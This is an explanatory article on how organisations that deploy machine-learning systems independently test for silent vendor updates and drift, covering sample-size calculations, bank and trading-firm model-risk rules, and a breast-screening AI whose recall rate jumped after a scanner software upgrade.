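# Independent testing by AI operators for changes in machine-learning algorithms

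## What the requirement asks of an operator

Independent testing for algorithm changes requires an organisation that uses a machine-learning system to check for itself, periodically and after every update it learns of, whether the system still behaves as it did when it was approved. No single law seems to state the requirement in these words. Versions of it appear in bank supervision, medical-device rules, police guidance, general AI statutes and the practice of firms that rent language models, and they differ on who must test, how often and against what.

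Suppose a clinic uses a model that reads patients' intake forms and marks those who should see a doctor the same day. The clinic tried the model for some months, found it right in 90% of cases and approved it. The vendor then replaces it overnight with a newer model, keeping the same product name and screen. In its release note, the vendor reports higher accuracy on its own test set, but nobody has tried the new model on the clinic's patients, so nobody knows whether it works better or worse for them.

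The clinic here is the operator, the organisation that runs an AI system in its own work or service. Laws and guidance also call it the deployer, user or adopter. The vendor is the developer, which builds the system and issues its updates, and which EU law calls the provider. Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) divides the duties between them in its guidance on medical software, *Monitoring the safety and effectiveness of digital technologies (real-world monitoring)*. The developer is legally responsible for keeping a device safe, but the adopter must assess the impact of the developer's updates. In England and Wales, a clinical-safety standard makes such monitoring a legal duty. The MHRA also warns adopters not to assume that the developer will bear full liability for harm.

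### How behaviour changes

The clinic's vendor made a model update, which is a change to the model's learned parameters through retraining, fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) or replacement.

A configuration change leaves the model's parameters as they were but alters something around the model, such as a filter, a routing rule, a decision threshold, or the system prompt (the standing instructions a language model receives before any user's text). If the vendor had only lowered the score above which a patient goes on the urgent list, the clinic would have seen longer urgent lists from an identical model. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) make this distinction in *Silent Updates* for hosted language models and similar systems, and observe that governance frameworks concentrate on the model while many changes happen in the system around it. An operator that asks only whether the model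 has changed can therefore get a truthful no even when the system has changed.

A model can drift without any action by its developer, because the data that reach it change or the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. The MHRA gives an example of each: a local population becomes older than the one in the training data, or a new Covid-19 variant brings different symptoms, so that a tool which diagnoses from symptoms makes errors. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, describe an algorithm that identified emergency patients at high risk of admission. Its performance dropped when the pandemic changed two inputs it relied on, respiratory rate and how patients arrived at hospital. Changes to equipment can also cause drift. In Aberdeen, a software upgrade to the mammography scanners shifted the output of a breast-screening model,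 although the model itself had not changed.

Regulators also distinguish locked algorithms from adaptive ones. *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a 2019 discussion paper from the US Food and Drug Administration, defines a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. It changes only when someone updates it. An adaptive algorithm changes its own behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same input may produce different outputs at different times. Locking prevents unplanned learning but does not protect against drift. Feng and colleagues point out that locked models tend to perform worse over time in a setting as changeable as a hospital.

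A locked algorithm gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, so the clinic can store 200 old intake forms with the approved version's outputs and rerun the forms every morning. If a locked system's output differs, someone has changed the model or its configuration. The check needs no correct answers and hardly any statistics. (Language models that change under an unchanged name are harder to check this way, because the same prompt can produce different answers by chance.) But the check cannot detect drift, because the old forms stay the same when the patients change. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) raises the same problem for AI "judges" that grade the output of clinical systems, and recommends pairing the fixed cases with clinicians' review of new ones.

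### Independent of whom, and of what

"Independent" can mean independent of the developer, of a team inside the operator, or of the data, and a test may be independent in one sense but not in another.

A vendor has a commercial interest in finding that its new version is better, and it picks the measure by which the version looks better. Independence from the developer means that somebody else decides whether it is better, though the two sides still talk. When an alarm goes off, Feng and colleagues want the model's original developers to work with clinicians, IT staff and statisticians, since the developers may be the only people who can find the cause.

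The clinic manager who chose the triage model and reported its savings is a poor judge of whether it has got worse. Feng and colleagues propose that hospitals set up quality assurance units for algorithms, based on their existing quality departments. Such a unit is independent in this sense only if it does not answer to the people who wanted the system.

The choice of test data matters as much as the choice of tester. An outside auditor who reruns the developer's test set can confirm the developer's calculations but will learn nothing about how the system performs on the clinic's patients. The UK's measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory (2025), likewise says that any evaluation of trustworthiness should match the context in which the system will work. A manager who is enthusiastic about the system and tests it on last month's patients has suitable data but is not impartial.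 In the strong sense, a test is independent when neither the system's builders nor those who profit from its approval control its data, method or verdict. A small clinic will rarely meet all of these conditions.

### The parts of a test

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, treat monitoring as a formal comparison of data from before release with data from a later time.

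The clinic draws a sample of recent cases and obtains a label for each, meaning the true outcome against which it can score the model. Here the label is a doctor's judgement, after the visit, of whether the patient needed same-day care. The clinic computes a statistic from the sample, such as the share of cases the model got right, and compares it with the baseline, which is the approved version's measured score of 90%. If the statistic crosses the alarm limit, the clinic treats the difference as real and acts on it. Because samples vary by chance, an unchanged model will sometimes cross the limit and cause a false alarm, and by convention testers often accept a 5% chance of that. Power is the probability that the test detects a real change of a given size, and 80% is a common target.

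Whether a test reveals a harmful change depends heavily on the statistic. Imagine that the old and new models each make 100 errors in 1,000 cases, but the old model's errors include 20 urgent patients it failed to mark, and the new model's include 60. Accuracy is 90% both times, yet three times as many urgent patients go home. Dolin and colleagues add that averages can mask a decline in one group of patients. The sample also matters, because a clinic that reviews only the patients the model marked will never find the ones it missed.

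An alarm limit also needs a planned response to a breach. The College of Policing's 2025 *Guidance on the continuous monitoring of artificial intelligence (AI) and evolving technologies* sets out what should follow a breach in a police force: human review, retesting, retraining and a return to the ethics committee.

### How many cases

Say the clinic wants to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%, with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. In terms of errors, the rate rises from *p*₀ = 0.10 to *p*₁ = 0.15, a difference δ of 0.05. If the clinic takes the baseline as known, the formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, part of a statistics handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the number of labelled cases:

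$$N \ge \left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}\,s_0 + z_{1-\beta}\,s_1}{\delta}\right)^2, \qquad s_0 = \sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}, \quad s_1 = \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}$$

Here *s*₀ and *s*₁ are the standard deviations of a single case, scored as right or wrong, at the two error rates.

The two *z* values come from the normal distribution: 1.96 for a 5% false-alarm rate that covers changes in either direction, and 0.84 for 80% power. The left-hand term in the numerator allows for chance variation in the sample when nothing has changed. The right-hand term adds enough margin for a real fall to cross the alarm limit four times in five. With the clinic's figures, the bracket comes to (1.96 × 0.300 + 0.84 × 0.357) / 0.05, or about 17.8. Its square is about 315, which rounds up to 316 cases. In that sample, an unchanged model would make about 32 errors and the degraded one about 47, with the alarm limit at about 42.

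Often the baseline is itself an estimate, or the clinic never measured the old version at all. It must then sample both versions, and luck affects both samples. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give the formula for the size of each sample, where *p̄* is the average of the two rates:

$$n = \frac{\left(z_{1-\alpha/2}\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_0-p_1)^2}$$

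The operator needs about 686 labelled cases per version, which means more than four times as much labelling in total for the same five-point fall.

An operator that keeps records can run the test with fewer labels. The clinic can run the new version on recent forms that the old version has already scored, and have a doctor label only the forms on which the two disagree. For a yes-or-no output, two versions that agree on a case are both right or both wrong, so that case doesn't affect the difference in their accuracy. If the versions disagree on 10% of forms, the clinic needs about 312 forms, but the doctor has to label only about 31. This works even after the vendor has withdrawn the old model, provided that the clinic saved the old model's outputs and the vendor lets it resubmit old forms.

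| What the clinic compares | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| New version against a known 90% baseline | 316 |
| The same, with an alarm only for a fall | 253 |
| The same, with an alarm only for a fall of more than two points | about 775 |
| Separate samples of the old and new versions | 686 of each |
| Both versions on the same forms, with 10% disagreement | 312, of which about 31 need labels |

The third row follows a suggestion by Dolin and colleagues, who let the operator choose a tolerated drop and test only whether the real drop exceeds it. This avoids alarms over trivial changes but requires a sample three times as large.

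These figures are approximate, and a correction that NIST recommends would add 20 cases to each of the first two rows. As Hickey and colleagues note, halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the sample needed. Against a known baseline, detecting a fall to 87.5% takes about 1,200 cases, while detecting a fall to 80% takes fewer than 90. A clinic that labels only 100 cases has about a 40% chance of detecting the five-point fall. Under the rule proposed in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026), a test that finds nothing is uninformative if it had less than 80% power to detect the smallest change that matters. If operators are required to test but the requirement does not address power, many of their reports of no change will be uninformative in this sense.

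Repeating the test makes a false alarm more likely. A clinic that runs the 5% test on a new sample every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year in which nothing changes. Hospitals have long used control charts to deal with this problem in other work. A control chart plots a statistic over time and signals an alarm when it crosses a control limit. According to Feng and colleagues, a carefully designed chart detects important changes as quickly as possible while keeping false alarms below a preset rate, but a hospital needs a statistician's help to choose and implement the procedure.

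### The argument for the requirement

The case for making operators test rests on four premises:

1. Systems change after the operator has approved them.
2. The developer's tests do not show the effect of a change at the operator's site.
3. The operator can detect the change.
4. Detection is worth its cost.

Systems change, but it is less clear how often they change in ways that matter. In *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a review of 94 studies of monitoring, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) stress that many shifts in data are harmless and that some failures produce no detectable shift.

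The claim about the developer's tests is more contestable. Feng and colleagues support it by observing that a model that works in one hospital or period may fail in another. But a developer that serves a hundred clinics has far more labelled cases than any one of them. If an update harms patients everywhere, the developer could detect it in days, while a single clinic would need months. Pooled data can hide local harm, however. If accuracy falls by five points at one of a hundred equal-sized clinics, the developer's overall figure falls by 0.05 points. The claim is therefore strong for drift and unusual sites, but weaker for an update that is bad for everyone, where requiring the developer to test and disclose might do more good.

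Operators' ability to detect changes depends first on labels. A clinic whose doctors review 20 cases a week needs about 16 weeks to collect 316 labels, and it keeps using the changed model in the meantime. Some labels arrive years late, and some never arrive because the system's own warning led to treatment that prevented the outcome. Operators can instead watch the input data, which need no labels, but *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), another literature review, cautions that the shifts found this way may not affect performance. An alarm also does not identify its cause. Leest and colleagues describe a website whose model predicts which customers will leave, and an alert that visits by younger users have dropped. The cause might be a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers, a competitor's sale that has changed customers' behaviour, or a fault in the site's own data feed. The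 statistics are the same in all three cases, but the first calls for waiting, the second for retraining the model and the third for repairing the feed.

The other obstacle is limited access to the models. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and found that none let outsiders confirm that the model on offer is the one in the published safety evaluation. Six of the nine had terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way. Requiring operators to test such systems probably also means requiring developers to permit the tests.

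The evidence on whether testing is worth its cost is mixed. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA came with a plan for surveillance after release, but that figure covers the tools' own plans, not whether testing by hospitals would be worth the cost. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) assign costs to an operator's choices to retrain a model, raise an alert and keep watching, or roll back to the previous version. Every retrained model must pass a staged trial before full release. They had predicted that this policy would never do meaningfully worse than simpler ones, but the prediction failed in tests on 13 data streams, eight real and five partly synthetic. When a retraining cost no more than a single wrong prediction, dropping the trial improved the net result on 11 of the 13, presumably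 because a trial also delays good updates. At higher retraining costs, the policy with the trial beat all three simpler policies (periodic retraining, retraining at every drift alarm, and doing nothing) on only four streams.

That result does not fully transfer to the clinic, which cannot retrain a vendor's model and can only complain, go back to the old version if the vendor still offers it, or stop using the product. It does show that checking has drawbacks beyond the labour. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) describes a way to reduce that labour by choosing which cases to label, so that the same number of labels gives a more precise estimate. Without such a method, at five minutes a case, 316 labels would take the clinic's doctors about 26 hours. If the clinic sees 50 patients a day, a five-point fall in accuracy means two or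 three more wrong triage decisions every day until someone notices. Most clinics would spend the 26 hours, but a shop whose model picks which shoes to show next might reasonably decide not to.

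## Banks and trading firms: validation by people who did not build the model

A large bank can come closer than a clinic to the strong sense of independence, because it can pay a separate team to find fault with its models. US supervisors have published advice on this since at least 2000. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 11-7 after its Federal Reserve letter number. Banks came to treat it as the standard. It defined a model broadly, as a quantitative method that turns input data into estimates, so it covered machine-learning credit scores as well as bond-pricing formulas. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and also supervises banks, adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 all three agencies replaced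 it with a shorter text, SR 26-2, which keeps most of the ideas but removes most of the pressure on banks to follow them.

### Effective challenge

The guiding principle of the 2011 guidance is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get the model changed. The Federal Reserve and OCC say this takes incentives, competence and influence. Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring model, and the lending department likes it because it approves more customers. A validator whose bonus depends on loan volume lacks the incentive to object. Someone who has never worked with credit scores lacks the competence, and a junior analyst whose reports nobody has to answer lacks the influence.

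The agencies were wary of a model's users as well as its developers. Users tend to complain about a model only when it hurts their results, and they may conclude that it is safe because its decisions have been profitable. The bank should therefore generally assign validation to people who neither built nor use the model and have no stake in the outcome. Developers remain an important source of information, but the bank can't treat them as objective or rely on them alone. Developers and users may do some of the testing if an independent party reviews their work and adds its own.

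A separate reporting line helps validators stay independent, but the agencies wanted supervisors to judge independence by actions and outcomes. One sign that validators have influence is a record of models the bank changed because of a validation. If a validation team has approved every model for ten years, the models may all have been excellent, but an examiner would want to look further.

Banks were to validate a model before its first use, review it at least once a year and validate material changes before putting them into use. The yearly review could simply confirm earlier work. The agencies didn't define a material change, so each bank had to decide which changes were material.

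### What the validators examine

Evaluating conceptual soundness means asking whether the model's design makes sense for its purpose. The validators of the credit score would read the vendor's documentation, question the choice of variables and check whether the people in the development data resemble the bank's own customers. A score developed on urban credit-card holders may rank farmers inaccurately, and a validator can suspect that before the bank makes any farm loans. The agencies wanted banks to review this evidence again whenever a model changed materially.

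Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what happened. One form is back-testing, which uses a period that played no part in the model's development. The standard example is value at risk, a trading model's estimate of a loss that a bank should rarely exceed. If the bank sets it at the 99% level, losses should exceed it on two or three days in a 250-day year. Ten such days would be strong evidence that the model understates risk, and a few in a single week might be too. A trading desk learns its results every evening, but a lender may wait years to learn whether a mortgage goes bad. For models with long horizons, the agencies asked banks to complement back-testing with early-warning measures that begin soon after a model is introduced.

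The agencies recommended that banks use parallel outcomes analysis when they adjust a model, which means checking the original and the adjusted model against the same real results. If the adjusted model does no better, it probably needs more work before it replaces the original. In lending, this comparison can be incomplete because a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. If the new version would approve applicants whom the old one refuses, the bank has no repayment records for those applicants unless it lends to some of them as a trial.

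Ongoing monitoring starts when the model goes into use and checks whether changes in products, clients or markets call for a different model. It includes process verification, which checks that the input data are still accurate, that only approved people can alter the code, and that every alteration is logged. If the bank runs the model itself, it can find changes in this log without statistical tests.

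Monitoring should also cover overrides, the cases in which staff ignore or reverse the model's output. If loan officers normally reverse 3% of the model's decisions but reverse 9% after an update, they have probably noticed a problem. This check needs no repayment data, but it depends on how closely the officers read the applications.

### Models whose code the bank cannot see

The 2011 guidance applied the same principles to bought models as to in-house ones. Vendors were to explain a product's design and intended use, supply test results, state its limitations, monitor its performance and disclose the findings to their clients. Banks still had to validate their own use of the product. Where a vendor kept its code secret, the Federal Reserve and OCC advised banks to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking.

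Sensitivity analysis means changing an input and observing how the output changes. The bank could take 500 old applications, raise each applicant's card debt by $1,000 and record how far the scores fall. If the average fall was 4 points when the bank approved the model and is 15 points after an update, the model now responds to debt differently, even if the vendor has not mentioned it. The bank needs permission to submit made-up cases, and some firms that rent out language models restrict this by contract.

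Benchmarking compares the model with another source of estimates, such as a credit bureau's score. A difference doesn't prove the model wrong, since the benchmark is only another prediction. The agencies also warned against being too reassured when the two agree. Two scores that rely on the same bureau data can be wrong in the same way.

The bank was also expected to monitor the vendor model's performance against the bank's own outcomes and keep a contingency plan in case the vendor withdrew the product. Small banks could meet these expectations without employing model developers, but they still had to make sure the models they bought suited them.

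### The population stability index

A bank that sees only a vendor's scores can still track how they are distributed. Credit modellers often use the population stability index for this. The bank divides the scores into bands, records the share of applicants in each band at approval (*e*, for expected) and compares it with the share now (*a*, for actual):

$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_{i}(a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

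Suppose that when the bank approved the model, it set five score bands that each held 20% of applicants. The bands now hold 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30%, from the lowest scores to the highest.

| Band | *e* | *a* | *a* − *e* | ln(*a*/*e*) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest scores | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.693 | 0.0693 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.05 | −0.288 | 0.0144 |
| Middle | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
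| Fourth | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.223 | 0.0112 |
| Highest scores | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.0405 |
| Sum | | | | | 0.1354 |

The index comes to about 0.135. No band can contribute a negative amount, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a fall in one band can't cancel a rise in another. By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means the population is stable, and one above 0.25 means a large shift. This result falls between the two, so the bank should look more closely.

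The index does not show the direction of the shift. If the shares had moved the other way, to 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10%, the index would still be 0.135, even though the bank would have many more low-scoring applicants.

The index also does not show why the scores shifted or whether they are still right. Suppose that, when the bank approved the model, 10, 6, 4, 2 and 1% of borrowers in the five bands defaulted within a year, or 4.6% overall. With the new shares of borrowers in each band, the same rates imply 3.5%, or 350 defaults among 10,000 borrowers. The bank will see about 350 if it is attracting safer customers, but about 460 if the vendor's update has raised scores for customers who are no safer than before. That difference is far too large to be chance, yet the index is 0.135 in both cases. After a year, repayment records would show which explanation is right, but the bank could find out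 on the first day by rescoring stored applications, as the clinic can with its old forms.

The index can also miss a serious change. If a recession doubles the default rate in every band but applicants' scores stay the same, each band still holds 20% of applicants and the index is zero, even though the overall default rate rises from 4.6% to 9.2%.

The rule of thumb also ignores sample size. A bank that compares 50 new applicants with a well-measured baseline will get an index of 0.135 or more by chance roughly one time in six. With 5,000 applicants, the index will exceed 0.002 by chance only about one time in twenty. The index also depends on the choice of bands. If the bank merges the bottom two bands and the top two, the same applicants give 0.118. The index is an early warning that is easy to compute, but a bank that used it alone would be leaving out outcomes analysis.

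### The replacement of April 2026

The OCC had begun to relax its approach before the agencies replaced the guidance. In October 2025, the OCC announced that it would no longer give community banks negative feedback solely for how often or how widely they validated their models (*OCC to ease examination, licensing requirements for community banks*, ABA Banking Journal, 2025). It counts banks with less than $30 billion in assets as community banks.

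SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, has the same title as the text it replaced. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks with many or complex models or unusual activities. It sets no enforceable standards, and "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". According to a footnote, however, the agencies may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk.

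Another footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to determine the controls through its risk management. Other AI stays in scope, so a machine-learning credit score is covered but a generative chatbot that explains the score to customers is not.

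Effective challenge survives, as do conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. The differences that matter most for detecting changes are in the detail.

| Matter | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular review | Every model at least once a year | Frequency varies with the model and its use |
| Changed models | Validate material changes before use | No such sentence; the frequency and scope of changes affect the timing of validation |
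| Who validates | Generally people who neither built nor use the model | Objective experts with enough independence; the rigour of the review matters more than organisational structure |
| Closed vendor code | Rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking | The same principles apply, with no method named for closed code |
| Vendor's own monitoring | Banks should expect it, with disclosure to clients | Not mentioned |

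Two definitions also narrowed. Model risk used to mean the potential for adverse consequences and now means the potential for adverse financial consequences. The term "model" now excludes deterministic rule-based processes that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. If the credit-score vendor adds a rule that sends every application above $50,000 to a loan officer, that configuration change may well fall outside the guidance, even though it affects which customers get a quick answer.

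### The agencies' reasons and the reply

OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, attributes it to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. An OCC news release (2026) describes the revision as part of a wider effort to reduce "unnecessary burden". There is a fair argument for this, since validation is expensive and a yearly review of a small model that nobody has changed may find nothing. Management Solutions' *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a consultancy's comparison of the two texts, describes the new approach as risk-based and proportionate, but notes that the 2011 text had no equivalent of the promise not to criticise.

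The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) agrees with the agencies that SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance, suited conventional statistical models and that applying it rigidly to large language models was slowing their careful adoption. But it objects that the agencies removed a framework without replacing it. It traces the 2011 guidance to the 2008 financial crisis, before which banks trusted models that underestimated how badly losses would coincide, without enough independent challenge. It adds that examiners will still ask how a bank tests and monitors its generative AI, because the general duty to run a safe and sound bank remains.

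The objection is strongest for models that change often. A yearly review might be enough for a scorecard that a bank redevelops every few years, but it is poorly suited to a hosted language model that its developer may alter several times between reviews. SR 11-7's provisions on material changes and ongoing monitoring would have covered some of those changes, provided that the bank knew of them or tested often enough to notice them. The 2026 guidance excludes such systems.

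Banks have their own reason to test whether a credit score has become too lenient, because the extra defaults cost them money and show up in their figures. Wrongly refusing good customers costs a bank less, and those refusals don't appear in the default figures. Once supervisors stop criticising weak validation in itself, tests for wrongful refusals depend more on fair-lending law and on the conscience of the bank's staff.

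The OCC said in its April bulletin that the three agencies would "in the near future" ask for comment on model risk management, and on banks' use of AI in particular. ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Seek Information on Banks’ Use of AI, Machine Learning* (2021) reported a similar request in March 2021. In June 2026 CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described the new request as planned, though examiners were already asking banks about their AI vendors and whether the banks could shut a system down. The FDIC has since sought comment on its examinations of banks' information technology, and FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* explains that this request touches on agentic AI. The promised joint request on models is separate and seems not to have appeared by late November 2026.

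Acting alone, the OCC issued a framework for its examiners on 4 November 2026. It covers what the federal government now calls "super intelligence", chiefly generative and agentic AI. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises that validation at a single point in time may be insufficient when model updates, prompts or a third party's modifications can change a system's behaviour. The OCC also lists vendor systems whose capabilities change without the bank being able to see it. The framework comes closer than SR 26-2 to addressing silent updates, but it creates no requirement. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) points out that a departure from the framework is not in itself grounds for a formal supervisory finding.

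### Trading firms: tests before an update

A faulty trading algorithm can disrupt a market in minutes, whereas a bad credit score loses money over months, so European law requires much of the testing before release. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, known as RTS 6, covers investment firms whose computers decide when and how to place orders. These firms must have clear methods for developing and testing an algorithm before they deploy or substantially update it. Every year they must also carry out a self-assessment and validation, which the risk-management function writes up in a report with help from technical staff. Firms remain responsible for compliance when they buy their trading software from someone else.

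Britain kept the standard after leaving the EU, and its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has checked how firms comply. For the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), staff read the latest self-assessments and validation reports of ten firms that trade on their own account, asked for more data and met the firms. Self-assessments had improved since a similar review in 2018. Most firms tested whether their algorithms worked properly with each exchange's systems and released new algorithms gradually, starting with small pilot trades.

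The weaknesses directly concern independence. Some self-assessments left out whole parts of the standard, such as IT outsourcing. At some firms, compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge them. Most firms simulated their algorithms' behaviour in their own test environments, some with invented market shocks and others with data from past crises. Firms that used third-party algorithms, however, relied on the vendor's simulations for this central test, even though they were subject to binding law. The FCA did not call this reliance a breach, but it criticised some of these firms for not understanding how the algorithms had been developed.

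The review is limited as evidence because the FCA reported that "some" or "most" firms followed a practice, without giving counts, and did not say how often testing had stopped a faulty algorithm. In *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to an information request, the FCA said it had used attestations, or formal assurances, with only two of the ten firms and had made no further data requests since the review.

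Whether a firm tests an update before releasing it also depends on whether it classes the update as material. Most firms in the review had a consistent definition of a material change, and some looked for changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor. The European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator, announced a briefing on algorithmic trading on 26 February (ESMA, 2026). According to the law firm Linklaters, the briefing identifies a risk that a series of small changes adds up to a material change that nobody has tested. For example, if a firm tests only changes that move an algorithm's average order size by more than 5%, ten successive increases of 2% would raise it by about 22% without any test. The firm can avoid this by comparing each new version with the last one it tested rather than the previous one. The briefing is not binding, as CMS's *ESMA Supervisory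 Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* notes, but it informs the national supervisors who enforce RTS 6.

### The Bank of England's expectations

Guidance for British banks is firmer than SR 26-2 but weaker than RTS 6. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published supervisory statement SS1/23 in May 2023. It took effect on 17 May 2024, according to the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023). A supervisory statement sets out what the regulator expects and does not have the force of a rule, but the expectations in SS1/23 are specific. They cover vendor models, according to a passage quoted in Katalysys' *Implementing Model Risk Management Principles (SS1/23)*. According to the legal site JD Supra, banks should also update their self-assessment at least once a year, a named senior manager is responsible for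 fixing shortcomings, and banks must be ready to show their plans to the PRA on request.

SS1/23 also requires banks to rerun performance tests on models that recalibrate themselves in use, according to WatersTechnology's *BoE model risk rule may drive real-time monitoring of AI*. Karolos Korkas, who heads algorithmic-trading model risk at Nomura, told the magazine that this might push banks towards real-time monitoring. If a model adjusts itself every day, a yearly validation soon no longer covers the version in use.

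Under the PRA's *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* (2026), UK banks with approval to use internal models have had to assess their stress-testing models against SS1/23 since 16 April 2026. The US agencies withdrew SR 11-7 the next day. SS1/23 is technology-neutral and was written with AI in mind, and Financial Institutions News reports that regulators intended to build on it for AI in 2026.

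There is little evidence on how well banks follow SS1/23. The nearest recent finding concerns the models banks use to estimate future loan losses for their accounts. After reviewing auditors' reports, the PRA wrote to banks' finance chiefs in September 2025. According to Regulation Tomorrow's (2025) summary, the letter said that model risk remained elevated in an unsettled economy and that banks should question how quickly their processes respond to new risks. The PRA (2025) has asked auditors to report in 2026 on whether banks have made progress in recognising changes in credit risk promptly.

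## Breast-screening AI after a scanner software upgrade

In Aberdeen, a scanner software upgrade made an unchanged breast-screening AI recommend far more women for further tests. De Vries and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, found this by running the AI on past images from NHS Grampian, the local health board. The AI's output did not affect any woman's care.

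### The vendor's threshold

The NHS invites women aged 50 to 71 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every three years. Two people read each set of images and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests, and a third settles disagreements. The AI, called Mia and made by Kheiron Medical Technologies, gives each set a score from 0 to 1 and recommends recall if the score reaches a threshold, which Kheiron had set at 0.1117. Mia complied with EU rules for medical devices, and Kheiron had trained it on images from four scanner manufacturers. But no one had evaluated it on the Selenia Dimensions, the Hologic model that Aberdeen used.

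The researchers used the records of 55,916 women screened between April 2016 and March 2019. Human readers had recalled 5.0% of the women, while Mia would have recalled 47.7% at the vendor's threshold. The researchers then gave the vendor a separate set of screens with known outcomes to choose thresholds for Aberdeen, and tested those thresholds on the 45,444 screens not used to choose them.

| On the 45,444 test screens | Vendor's threshold | Local thresholds | First human reader |
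|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 21,929 (48.3%) | 5,896 (13.0%) | 2,446 (5.4%) |
| Screen-detected cancers recalled, of 303 | 298 | 277 | 261 |

Mia ranked women well by their likelihood of having cancer, even when its threshold was badly wrong. Given a randomly chosen woman with cancer and another without it, Mia scores the first higher about 95% of the time. Raising the threshold spared about 16,000 women a recall, but Mia no longer flagged 21 of the 298 cancers. The resulting recall rate of 13.0% was still above the British programme's limit of 9%, which applies to the whole process of double reading and arbitration. The researchers agreed with the vendor that Mia should work alongside human readers.

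Human readers had already found the 303 cancers, so these cases can't show whether Mia finds cancers that people miss. To test that, the researchers used interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Mia would have recalled 47 of the 138 women with interval cancers (34.1%). Picking 13% of women at random would have recalled about 18, so the result is well above chance, but nobody knows how many of the 47 cancers further tests would have found.

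The vendor ran the software and set the thresholds for this evaluation. University data scientists calculated the results in a secure environment that the vendor could not enter. The data and results were therefore independent of the vendor, but the choice of thresholds was not.

### A jump on four scanners

The vendor first set a single threshold for Aberdeen, 0.2938. With that threshold, the recall rate jumped on four of the five scanners, on a different date for each. The researchers checked the image headers, the technical data stored with each image, and found that the jumps matched an upgrade of the scanner software from version 1.7 to 1.8. They estimated that one scanner was upgraded around September 2016 and the other three between February and May 2019. The fifth scanner, a mobile unit, kept the old version.

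Mia's monthly recall rate roughly tripled, from 8.3%–13.2% under version 1.7 to 23.8%–38.6% under version 1.8. The first human reader's monthly recall rate ranged from 3.8% to 6.9% before the upgrade and from 2.5% to 7.9% after it, and the first reader's accuracy changed little.

This is unusually good evidence that the upgrade was the cause. If the women coming for screening had changed, the human readers would probably have recalled more of them too. If a service-wide event had been responsible, the AI's recall rate would have jumped on all four scanners at the same time. It is less clear what exactly changed in the images. The upgrade included several enhancements that may alter images in ways that affect software, but they didn't make the images harder for people to read.

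Rerunning stored mammograms would have missed all this, because the upgrade affects only new images.

### Setting the threshold again

The vendor replaced the single threshold with one for each software version, 0.2712 before the upgrade and 0.4319 after it. These produced the 13.0% in the table. To find each threshold *t*, the vendor used a rule that the researchers give in an appendix:

$$t^{*} = \arg\min_t \left|\,\mathrm{TPR}(t) + \mathrm{FPR}(t) - 1\,\right|$$

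TPR is the true positive rate, or sensitivity, the share of cancers that score at or above *t*. FPR is the false positive rate, the share of healthy women who score at or above *t*. The expression is zero when sensitivity equals specificity, the share of healthy women not recalled, so the rule balances the two. On the test screens, sensitivity was 91.4% and specificity was 87.6%.

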